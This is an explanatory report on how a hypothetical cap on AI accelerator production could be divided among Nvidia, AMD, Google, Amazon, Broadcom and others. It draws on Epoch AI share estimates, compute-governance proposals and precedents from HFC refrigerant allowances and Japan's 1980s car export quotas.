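# Dividing a capped output of AI chips among Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies and new chip designers

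## What would be capped, and why must the total be divided among chip designers?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of large matrices. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators. The largest models need many thousands of them at once, so several researchers who want the option of slowing AI have discussed limiting how many the world makes each year. An output cap is a binding limit on total accelerator output in a year. No government has adopted one. If one did, a handful of companies would immediately want to know how much of the total each could claim. A company's quota share is its percentage of that total.

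A cap also needs a unit. If regulators counted chips, a company could stay within its quota while making each chip bigger and faster. A common alternative is to count H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip from 2022) needed to match an accelerator's peak 8-bit computing speed. A chip three times as fast as an H100 on that measure uses three units of quota.

### How an accelerator comes about

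A chip designer is the company that specifies an accelerator and then sells or uses it. Most designers own no factory that could make the chip. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the main American designers, with Broadcom unusual in developing chips jointly with data-centre operators, such as Google, that want their own designs.

The designer sends its finished layout to a contract manufacturer, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packager then joins the processor and memory into a single package. TSMC does most of this work too, using a process called CoWoS. Other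 firms mount the packages on boards and install the boards in racks, which go to a buyer, typically a cloud company or an AI developer.

Very few firms operate at each step of the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of its chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent and Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent. Counts of the factories vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives fewer than 20, while *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives dozens, presumably because they draw the boundary in different places. Either number is small enough for inspectors to visit every factory, which is the main practical argument for acting at the point of production. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that tracking new chips looks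 considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold and distributed.

The effect of a quota depends on what a designer does with its chips. Nvidia and AMD are merchant sellers, which make their profit by selling accelerators to other companies. Google and Amazon are own-use designers, which develop chips mainly for their own data centres and earn money by running services on them or renting out computing time. They also buy many chips from Nvidia, so they are its customers as well as its rivals. A merchant seller that runs out of quota loses sales, while an own-use designer has to buy another company's chips at whatever they then cost or do without.

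### What has been proposed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a "compute quota", a regulation that would limit how much AI computing power manufacturers could produce each year. This would cap the computing power anyone could devote to AI and slow the growth in its use, possibly giving safety research time to catch up. Sastry and colleagues do not recommend a quota. They call it crude and expect it to raise the price of computing power, which would most hurt those who can already barely afford it. They also expect it to discourage investment in factories, so extra chips might take years to arrive if governments later lifted the quota. A quota alone would also give a government no way to choose who gets the chips, other than by pricing some buyers out.

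As an alternative, they describe a "compute reserve". A government, or a group of governments, would buy most or all leading-edge chips at fair market value and release them at a pace it thought safe. In their example, every order from the previous six months could go through at up to half its size, and the reserve would buy the other half and hold it for at least six more months. This would divide the chips among buyers. Designers would still sell everything they could get made, so they would not need quota shares.

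*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working scheme. Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip. Countries or blocs (the paper names the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would then allocate production quotas to their domestic manufacturers, under an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set level. It would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against factory output and shipping data. Penalties for cheating could go as far as losing the licence and access to lithography tools. The paper bases the scheme on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output.

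*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China, gives a cap a smaller role. Its article on chip production is mostly about monitoring. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. But one paragraph lets the treaty's Executive Council limit total annual production. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". It is meant to stop a country from building up excess capacity or a stockpile, then leaving the treaty and racing ahead.

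Scher and colleagues offer a ban on all new AI chips as another option if monitoring proves infeasible, though the world would lose whatever useful work those chips would have done. Barnett and colleagues, at the same institute, outline such a ban, which they call a "Chip Production Moratorium". The total has to be divided among companies only if the cap is above zero, since a complete halt leaves nothing to divide.

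*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues. The count is incomplete, because the comparison leaves out works that introduce only a single policy, and neither Sastry and colleagues nor Barnett and colleagues are among the eight. Still, it probably reflects how little attention caps have received compared with inspections, chip registries and export controls.

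### Where the politics stand

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. The measures under discussion, according to *The problem with slowing down AI* in The Times of Israel, covered models and the companies that train them, but not chip output. President Trump rejected the call two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

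By early December the debate had moved somewhat closer to hardware. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported. Both steps again concern models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on AI companies' inputs and methods, including their computing power, as the most representative version of a slowdown so far, though it concedes that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like. Limiting the computing power that Anthropic may use is still different from limiting how many chips Nvidia may order from TSMC.

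The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections affected investors' mood more than policy. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported that Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 percent and AMD's 17.3 percent in the sell-off afterwards. It also reported that a bill to pause data-centre construction had not become law, and that the Trump administration still wanted companies to race ahead and regulate themselves. Investors feared curbs on data centres, which reduce demand for chips, so the falls don't show how they would view an output cap, which reduces supply and leaves buyers competing for what remains. The current debate in Washington about chips themselves is over China's access to them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to Beijing and robust enforcement of the existing controls.

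### First among states, then among firms

None of the proposals contains a rule for setting firms' shares. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the states that would hand out quotas and list factors that might lead governments to adjust them, such as risk assessments, demand and stockpiles. They do not give a formula or principle for how much any one manufacturer should receive. Scher and colleagues would limit the total but do not provide for shares for countries or companies. Sastry and colleagues also address only the total.

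The omission is understandable, because the concern is how much computing power exists. Whether Nvidia or AMD designed a given H100-equivalent hardly matters for that total, though it matters a great deal to the two companies.

A worldwide cap must be divided among states before it is divided among chip designers. An Nvidia accelerator might be designed in California, contain a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and be bound for a data centre in Texas, so someone has to decide which country's quota it counts against. If chips count where their designer has its headquarters, the United States receives most of the world's total, because Nvidia designs the large majority of accelerators. If they count where the factory stands, most of the total goes to Taiwan. The phrase "domestic manufacturers" in Al Ramiah and colleagues' scheme suggests the factory's location. On that reading,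 Taiwan's government would allocate most of the quota on which American designers depend, and the United States seems very unlikely to agree to that. The treaty draft creates the opposite problem, because the Executive Council that could limit production would begin with only the United States and China as members, and Taiwan would have no seat.

China makes the division harder because it has its own emerging supply chain and would presumably want a national share large enough for that industry to grow. There is little sign of a bargain between China and the United States. Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei himself concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable. Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Beijing promised in November to take "necessary measures" against new American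 restrictions on its access to AI chips.

If the states did agree, the division among firms would depend on who holds the quota. A quota for TSMC, checked by inspectors, would be simplest for a regulator because TSMC makes accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon alike, but it would leave TSMC to decide which of them got fewer chips. TSMC might cut every order by the same fraction, protect its largest customers or those with long contracts, or sell production slots to the highest bidders. A quota for the memory makers would have much the same effect earlier in the supply chain, where SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would choose. If governments want a say in how designers fare, they have to assign shares to the designers and have TSMC fill orders only within those shares.

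### What a share is worth

Companies would fight over quota shares because of scarcity rent, the extra profit per chip that arises when a cap keeps supply below demand. As an invented example, suppose that without a cap the world makes 1,000 accelerators a year, each costing its designer $12,000 and selling for $30,000, for a profit of $18,000. A cap then cuts output to 800. Buyers still want more than 800 at the old price, so they bid against one another until the price reaches $36,000 and demand falls to match supply. Each chip still costs $12,000, so the profit on it rises to $24,000, and the additional $6,000 is the scarcity rent.

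The scarcity rent on 800 chips is $4.8 million, all paid by buyers. One percentage point of quota is eight chips, so a company that gains a point from a rival gains $48,000 in scarcity rent, or $192,000 including the ordinary profit on those chips. In this example, designers as a group also gain. They lose $3.6 million of ordinary profit on the 200 chips that nobody makes, but the rent is larger than that loss, so their total profit rises from $18 million to $19.2 million. This result depends on how far the price rises. If it had stopped at $34,000, they would have earned $17.6 million, less than without the cap. Sastry and colleagues think a quota is unlikely to raise real chipmakers' profits.

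If TSMC holds the quota, it can collect the rent instead of the designers by raising its charges until a chip costs the designer $18,000 rather than $12,000. The designer then makes its old profit per chip, but on fewer chips. A company that designs chips for its own use, such as Google, does not sell them at the higher price, but it gains from having its own quota because each accelerator it makes is one it does not have to buy for $36,000.

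## How much of today's output belongs to each designer?

Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of the largest designers' AI chip output in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the companies that sell the most AI chips, puts Nvidia's output at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total of about 4.5 million for the five companies it covers. Google had 976,000 (22 percent), AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000 (5 percent each), and Huawei 132,000 (3 percent).

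These figures are consistent with the estimates of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a detailed public count of accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data puts Huawei at 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, an average of just over 132,000 per quarter. A companion document, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components, lists 335,000 Trainium2 chips for Amazon in the fourth quarter. Each has about 66 percent of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal 221,000 H100-equivalents.

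Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That equals 2 million H100-equivalents, twice Google's figure for the end of 2025. Google's share may not have risen, though. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the five designers' combined output grew at that pace, it was roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in the quarter, and Google's share was again about 22 percent.

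### Working backwards from revenue

Chip designers rarely disclose how many accelerators they ship, so Epoch mostly estimates the number from financial figures. Nvidia's shipments are the easiest to estimate because it reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, and its executives describe roughly how that revenue divides among chip models. Epoch divides each model's share of the revenue by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed that the company sold 4 million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion. That averages $25,000 per chip, which provides a check on one of Epoch's prices.

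He also gave a figure for the next generation, Blackwell, which works out to 3 million chips by October 2025. Epoch had used its model to estimate 2.54 million, about 15 percent fewer. That is a fairly large error, given that the public evidence is better for Nvidia than for any other designer.

AMD reports revenue from accelerators and server processors together, so Epoch could only estimate that accelerators made up between 25 and 40 percent of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

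Google's figure takes more steps. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year, and custom accelerators made up around 65 percent of that, or $13 billion. Epoch attributes some $12 billion of it to Google. To turn the spending into chips, it needs the price Google pays, which it estimates as

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin).

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on Broadcom's margin, and Epoch considers anything from 50 to 65 percent plausible. A TPU that costs Broadcom $5,000 to produce would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent. If Google had bought only that model, $12 billion would have paid for 1.2 million chips at the lower price or 840,000 at the higher one.

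Epoch now bases its Amazon estimate mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Its Huawei estimate combines those of outside analysts, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch prefers the higher figure because SemiAnalysis explains its calculations in far more detail, and because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

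In most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Revisions can be just as large. The *Changelog* records that in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, mainly because it had changed its view of which models were in production and when. If the old Trainium2 count were right and the extra chips were spread evenly over time, Amazon's share in the last quarter of 2025 would have been about 8 percent instead of 5.

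These figures are too loose to support quotas that companies would accept. A government would need production records from TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers, including designers that Epoch leaves out, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch thinks these other designers together hold less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is small beside Nvidia's share but could be more than AMD's.

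### Chips, computing power, dollars or memory

Even with better records, each designer's share would depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives the number of chips, their H100-equivalents and their approximate purchase cost for each quarter, so the same quarter can be divided in three ways. The table below does this for the third quarter of 2024. It also shows Voronoi's shares for late 2025 and Epoch AI's estimates of each designer's share of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging supply in 2025.

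| Designer | Number of chips, Q3 2024 | H100-equivalents, Q3 2024 | Purchase cost, Q3 2024 | H100-equivalents, Q4 2025 | HBM by value, 2025 | CoWoS wafers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 61% | 80% | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Google | 25% | 13% | 7% | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Amazon | 17% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| AMD | 6% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 6% | 3% | in "other" | in "other" |
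| Other or unassigned | not counted | not counted | not counted | not counted | 10% | 13% |

(Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding. Amazon's 2024 figures predate the cut in Epoch's Trainium2 count, so its shares of chips and computing power are too high. Its share of cost leaves out older chips for which Epoch lists no price. Its CoWoS share is what remains of the four big designers' total after subtracting the other three.)

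Nvidia's share for the same three months is 47, 61 or 80 percent, depending on the measure. A count of chips overstates Google's share because many of its TPUs are small. In that quarter Google received about 358,000 of a model called v5e, each equivalent to only a fifth of an H100. The count understates AMD's share because one MI300X, its main accelerator at the time, is equivalent to 1.3 H100s but counts as one chip.

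Nvidia's share is largest when output is measured in money, because its customers pay far more for the same peak speed. By Epoch's prices, an H100-equivalent costs $25,000 when bought as an H100 and about $9,500 as AMD's MI300X. Google pays roughly $5,200 per H100-equivalent for its newer TPU v7, and Amazon pays around $6,000 for Trainium2. Companies that design chips for their own use could fairly object to this measure, because Nvidia's price includes its profit, while Google and Amazon take their profit later, when they rent out the computing time.

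Counting output by memory also favours Nvidia. Its latest Blackwell chip, the B300, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, against 80 in an H100. Google's v6e has twice the 8-bit speed of the older v5p but much less memory, so it would use little of a quota counted in HBM. Part of the gap in the table comes from Epoch's method. Epoch includes the memory that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock, but it has no comparable figures for Google and Amazon and probably understates what they use. The research firm TrendForce gives Nvidia about the same share of HBM (68 percent) and gives slightly larger shares to AMD (10 percent), Google (9 percent) and Amazon (8 percent).

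H100-equivalents come closest to measuring what a cap is meant to limit, but they are based on theoretical peak speed. The H200, for example, is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It runs many models faster but still counts as one unit. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also improved. If designers kept up those improvements under a cap that froze H100-equivalents, the capacity to run agents could still rise by about three-quarters a year. The designers best at memory and networking would get the most out of each unit of quota.

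American export controls use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, which leaves TPP unchanged, and Epoch AI notes that choosing between TPP and H100-equivalents seldom affects how one chip compares with another. A chip with exceptionally fast 4-bit arithmetic would be an exception. TPP is calculated with whichever format gives the highest score, so the chip would use up a larger share of a quota set in TPP than of one set in H100-equivalents.

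A regulator could also use TPP to decide which chips count toward the cap. The October 2023 version of the export controls set the main threshold at 4,800. Published figures collected by Epoch AI put the Siyuan 590, an accelerator from the Chinese designer Cambricon, on both sides of that threshold. Its reported 8-bit speed gives a TPP of about 4,100, the brokerage Bernstein puts it at 4,493, and its reported 16-bit speed gives about 5,500. Inspectors enforcing a cap would therefore have to test chips themselves.

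Designers also adapt their chips to regulatory thresholds. Nvidia weakened its Hopper design to make the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, and analysts think it shipped around a million of them in 2024. If a cap exempted slower chips, designers would probably make new chips slow enough to qualify.

### Which months to count

If quota shares depend on past output, governments also have to choose a base period, the months or years whose output counts. Nvidia's share of all the computing power Epoch has counted fell from 100 percent in early 2022 to a little over 60 percent by the January 2026 edition, but much of that fall occurs because the data start later for other designers. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google, which was already making TPUs in early 2022, and in 2024 for everyone else.

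Nvidia's share of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table fell from 84 percent in the final quarter of 2023 to 62 percent in the next quarter. Its share of the combined Nvidia and Google total fell only from 84 percent to 82. Nearly all the rest of the drop comes from adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei to the data. Using the early years as a base period would overstate Nvidia's share because the table lacks records for those rivals.

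AMD's share rose from 6 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 12 percent in the third, and was down to 5 percent at the end of 2025. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, accounts for part of the peak, because AMD delivered most of its 44,500 chips in the middle of 2024. AMD would presumably want the base period to include 2024, and its rivals could reply that such an order does not recur every year.

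Nvidia's share of CoWoS packaging also grew between 2024 and 2025. Its use doubled from 187,000 wafers to 377,000, while AMD's rose from about 49,000 to 55,000 and Google's from 51,000 to 81,000. AMD's share therefore fell from 14 percent to 9 and Google's from about 15 to 13, although both companies were making more chips. Nvidia's share of HBM rose even more sharply, from 46 percent to 69.

Some of that rise came from government policy. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China, and Epoch AI thinks this freed a meaningful part of the supply for American designers. But new export restrictions in April 2025 hurt Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell, and AMD wrote down $800 million of its comparable MI308X chips. Both could ask a regulator to add back the sales they lost. Chinese designers would have at least as good a case,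 since the HBM restrictions limited how much memory they could buy.

Each designer's share depends on whether governments count a chip when the factory finishes it or when the designer sells it. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which is three times AMD's output in the last quarter of that year. Those chips would strengthen Nvidia's claim only if governments counted production rather than sales.

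A single quarter is a poor basis for calculating each designer's share. Google tends to switch production from one TPU to its successor with little overlap, so its output can jump. The same calculation gives Google about 22 percent of the total for the third quarter of 2026 but only 14 percent for the second. A change of chip generation also complicates Nvidia's quarterly figures. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, by the autumn of 2026, but Epoch AI found no Rubin revenue in its accounts up to July.

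A longer base period smooths out these jumps, but the industry's rapid growth limits the effect. If total output rises 2.5-fold a year, the last year of a three-year base period accounts for 64 percent of its chips. Governments could instead average each company's yearly shares, so that every year has the same weight. On Epoch's CoWoS figures for 2024 and 2025, AMD would get 10.5 percent if governments added the two years together and 11.3 percent if they averaged its yearly shares.

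Any base period that has already ended will miss the growth since then. Broadcom forecasts AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion, including networking chips, for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If the forecast is right, Broadcom's AI chip revenue in those three months will exceed its total for all of 2025.

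### Google's chip or Broadcom's?

That growth might belong to Broadcom or to its customers, depending on who counts as the designer. Google decides the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch counts them as Google's, while the bank JP Morgan counts them as Broadcom's. JP Morgan assigns Broadcom 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, some of which may be for Meta's chips. That would be about 15 percent of the world's supply. If quota went to the company that places the order, Broadcom would get a larger share than AMD, and Google would get none.

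Assigning the quota for Google's TPUs to Broadcom would be easier to administer, because it could be based on TSMC's order book. The case for assigning it to Google seems stronger, because Google pays for the chips, uses most of them and decides what they should do. If Broadcom held the quota, Google could not take its next TPU to another design partner without losing its share of the output, and Broadcom could raise its price or favour another customer. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and it works with Meta too.

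Amazon's claim to Trainium is even stronger. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the chip with help from outside firms Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from TPUs. A government seems unlikely to treat Trainium as Marvell's or Alchip's, though they could argue that they supply part of the design.

Crediting output to the company that specifies the chip would disadvantage Broadcom's newer customers. OpenAI would have no output in a 2025 base period. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed, so its output would look substantial if counted in chips but small in H100-equivalents. If Broadcom held the quota instead, both companies could use the quota it earned from its long history of making TPUs.

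The rules would also need to cover chips sold to other companies and mergers between designers. Google has started selling TPU systems to other companies, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* puts demand from Anthropic alone at a million chips or more. Those chips would presumably count towards Google's quota whoever ends up owning them. Mergers are harder to handle, because if a designer's quota passed to its buyer, the largest companies could enlarge their shares by buying small rivals. Nvidia, for example, has taken over much of Groq, a start-up with its own line of accelerators, in a deal that Epoch AI calls a quasi-acquisition.

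### How TSMC and the memory makers ration capacity now

Even without a cap, chip designers already compete for a limited supply. The limit has been packaging and memory rather than the processor itself. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 10 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more of the newest kind than all four together. The four also used about 87 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging method, and 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a separate analysis of a slightly earlier period, Epoch AI estimated that they used 12 percent of logic and more than 90 percent of both packaging and memory.

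During 2025, the scarcer input shifted from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, but their share fell to around 85 percent as TSMC expanded from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025, by which time SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

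When capacity runs short, most of it has already gone to companies that ordered early. Designers make purchase commitments to TSMC and the memory makers well before they need the parts, sometimes paying part of the price in advance. Large, long-term commitments can also bring better terms. Nvidia told investors that it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components", and at the end of January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials that Epoch believes were largely HBM. AMD had $752 million of raw materials two months later. A smaller designer whose chip sells better than expected can't easily make more within the year, because the memory it needs is already under contract to someone else.

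This matters if quotas are based on past output. A designer's output in 2025 depended partly on customer demand and partly on how much HBM and packaging it had been willing and able to order the year before. AMD's smaller share may reflect both. Demand for its MI325X chip was weak in the first half of 2025, and it then had to increase production of the chip's successor when memory was scarcest.

A cap would also reduce the value of contracts that designers have already signed. If it held output below what TSMC and the memory makers could supply, packaging slots and HBM would no longer be scarce, and ordering them early would help a designer only if it had enough quota to use them. Nvidia has the most to lose because it has committed the most money. Unless the agreement released it from those orders, it could have to pay for memory that it wasn't allowed to use.

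## How have governments divided a capped output among firms?

Governments have divided limited supplies of other products among competing companies, though nobody has yet had to divide accelerators among Nvidia and its rivals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides refrigerants among the companies that make and import them, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) divides the production of controlled drugs. Japan's trade ministry divided car exports to the United States for thirteen years. The European Union gives factories some of the permits they need to emit carbon dioxide. In each case companies received at least some of their quota free, and the rule for dividing the quotas affected which companies could grow.

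The simplest rule is a historical split, which fixes quota shares in proportion to output in a base period. An updated split regularly recalculates the shares from recent output or orders. A share-ceiling split starts from past output but caps each company's share at a set percentage and gives the excess to its rivals. Governments can also set aside part of the total as a newcomer reserve for companies with little or no past output.

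### Refrigerants: shares from a fixed past

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are potent greenhouse gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts their production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. The yearly limit was 90 percent of a baseline until 2023, is 60 percent from 2024 to 2028 and will fall to 30 percent in 2029. A company needs allowances for all the HFCs it makes or imports, and it may sell unused allowances.

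Congress set the total and left the division to the EPA, which chose a historical split. The formula, as Pan (2025), in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, explained when upholding it for a federal appeals court, starts from each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The EPA averages those years and compares the result with everyone else's:

allowances = total allowances × (company's average ÷ sum of all companies' averages).

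Suppose a company's best three years were 10, 12 and 14 units, for an average of 12. If all the companies' averages add up to 120 and the EPA has 90 allowances to give out, the company gets nine. Using the best years protects a company that had a fire or a strike in another year. It also favours erratic companies over steady ones, because a company with 30 units a year for three years and none for the other six gets as many allowances as one with 30 units in all nine.

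The EPA first used this formula for 2022 and 2023. When the total fell by a third in 2024, the agency kept the same base years, so established companies' allowances shrank by roughly the same proportion. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023) also required a company to have made or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022 to receive allowances. Otherwise a company that had left the business could have kept collecting allowances and selling them.

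Companies that had grown after 2019 lost out. One was IGas, which imports HFCs for servicing existing equipment. It argued that this trade had expanded in recent years and that the older figures favoured companies in other lines of business. The EPA had asked for comments on adding 2020 and 2021 to the base period, but decided against it. The pandemic had distorted trade in those years, the EPA had checked the older figures more thoroughly, and changing the shares would disrupt companies that had planned around them. The EPA also suspected that some companies had anticipated the AIM Act and built up stocks, which IGas disputed.

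In August 2025 the court ruled for the EPA. Its reasons were the pandemic and the disruption that new shares might cause, and it did not decide whether anyone had stockpiled. IGas had also argued that companies that did well in an abnormal year deserved credit for it, but Judge Pan treated that as a policy choice for the agency.

Another small company, Choice, challenged the law itself. It claimed that the rule gave more than 20 percent of its market share to others, including end users such as the government, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Choice argued that Congress had not said how to allocate 98 percent of the allowances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Asked to Settle Refrigerants Regulation Dispute* (2026). The appeals court had found that Congress gave enough guidance by modelling the AIM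 Act on two earlier refrigerant phase-outs, in which the EPA had divided allowances by market share. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

The ruling suggests that Congress could cap accelerator output and let an agency choose the formula for dividing it, but that isn't certain. Pan called the division of HFC allowances a "technical issue" on which an agency needs little direction, and noted that Congress must give more direction when the agency's decision affects the whole national economy, as a cap on AI chips might well do. Congress would also have no earlier chip quota to use as a model.

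Much of the established industry sided with the EPA. Two trade associations of HFC producers and importers joined the case to defend the rule, and another, whose members account for 70 percent of the market by value, had supported leaving out 2020 and 2021. Distributors' and contractors' associations warned that changing the rule could disrupt supply chains and raise costs, according to Contracting Business' *Supreme Court Lets EPA AIM Act Refrigerant Allocation Rule Stand*. Companies that have planned around a set of shares have a reason to defend it, so the first division of a capped total may last much longer than intended.

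The EPA's 2021 rule set aside less than 3 percent of consumption allowances for newcomers and some companies the agency had previously missed. No newcomer could receive more than 200,000 units, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

From 2024 these companies joined the general pool. Because they lacked the history that established companies had, the EPA estimated an average for each by taking its 2023 allowances and reversing the percentage cut that established companies had taken that year. If established companies had received 80 percent of their best-three-year averages, a newcomer with eight allowances would count as having an average of ten. Newcomers therefore keep roughly the share they started with, and have to buy allowances from others to grow beyond it.

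### Cars: shares set by a ministry

In 1981 the Reagan administration wanted fewer Japanese cars in the United States but did not want to impose its own quota, so Japan agreed to limit its exports "voluntarily". *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) puts the limit at 1.68 million cars for each of the first three years, about 8 percent below exports in 1980. The limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. Japan kept the restraint until March 1994, long after Washington had stopped asking for it.

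Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) divided the total among the carmakers. It based the initial shares on each company's exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked exports every month, according to Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*. Cohen's *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* describes a MITI official's visit to the Justice Department in Washington to learn how Japan could limit exports without breaking American antitrust law. The carmakers needed orders from their government because American courts might have treated a private agreement as an illegal restraint of trade. Nvidia and AMD would run a similar risk if they agreed on quota shares.

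American buyers still wanted Japanese cars, so prices rose. Cohen cites an estimate by the economist Robert Crandall that by mid-1984 prices were 20 to 30 percent higher than they would have been without the restraint, which raised the Japanese companies' profits that year by as much as $3 billion. The large carmakers, Toyota, Nissan and Honda, gained most. Using share prices, Ries (1993) found in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships* that carmakers' profits rose, but that among their suppliers only the large ones and those making specialised parts seem to have shared in the increase.

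Smaller carmakers wanted volume more than high prices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MITI Plays Old Game With Trial Balloon on Car Quotas* (1985), Toyota and Nissan had reason to be happy with the limit in 1985, while Isuzu, Suzuki and Mitsubishi were eager to ship more. They had complained that the quotas for 1981 to 1984 unfairly held back their growth, and when the total rose in 1985, MITI gave them most of the increase. The table uses the quotas listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Quotas Draw Mixed Reviews*.

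| Carmaker | 1984 quota (thousands) | 1985 quota (thousands) | Increase | Share of total, 1984 | Share of total, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 552 | 617 | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Nissan | 487 | 545 | 12% | 26% | 24% |
| Honda | 372 | 427 | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| Mazda | 173 | 228 | 32% | 9% | 10% |
| Mitsubishi | 123 | 194 | 58% | 7% | 8% |
| Subaru | 76 | 108 | 42% | 4% | 5% |
| Isuzu | 50 | 120 | 140% | 3% | 5% |
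| Suzuki | 17 | 61 | 259% | 1% | 3% |
| All | 1,850 | 2,300 | 24% | 100% | 100% |

(Quota years run from April to March. Shares may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

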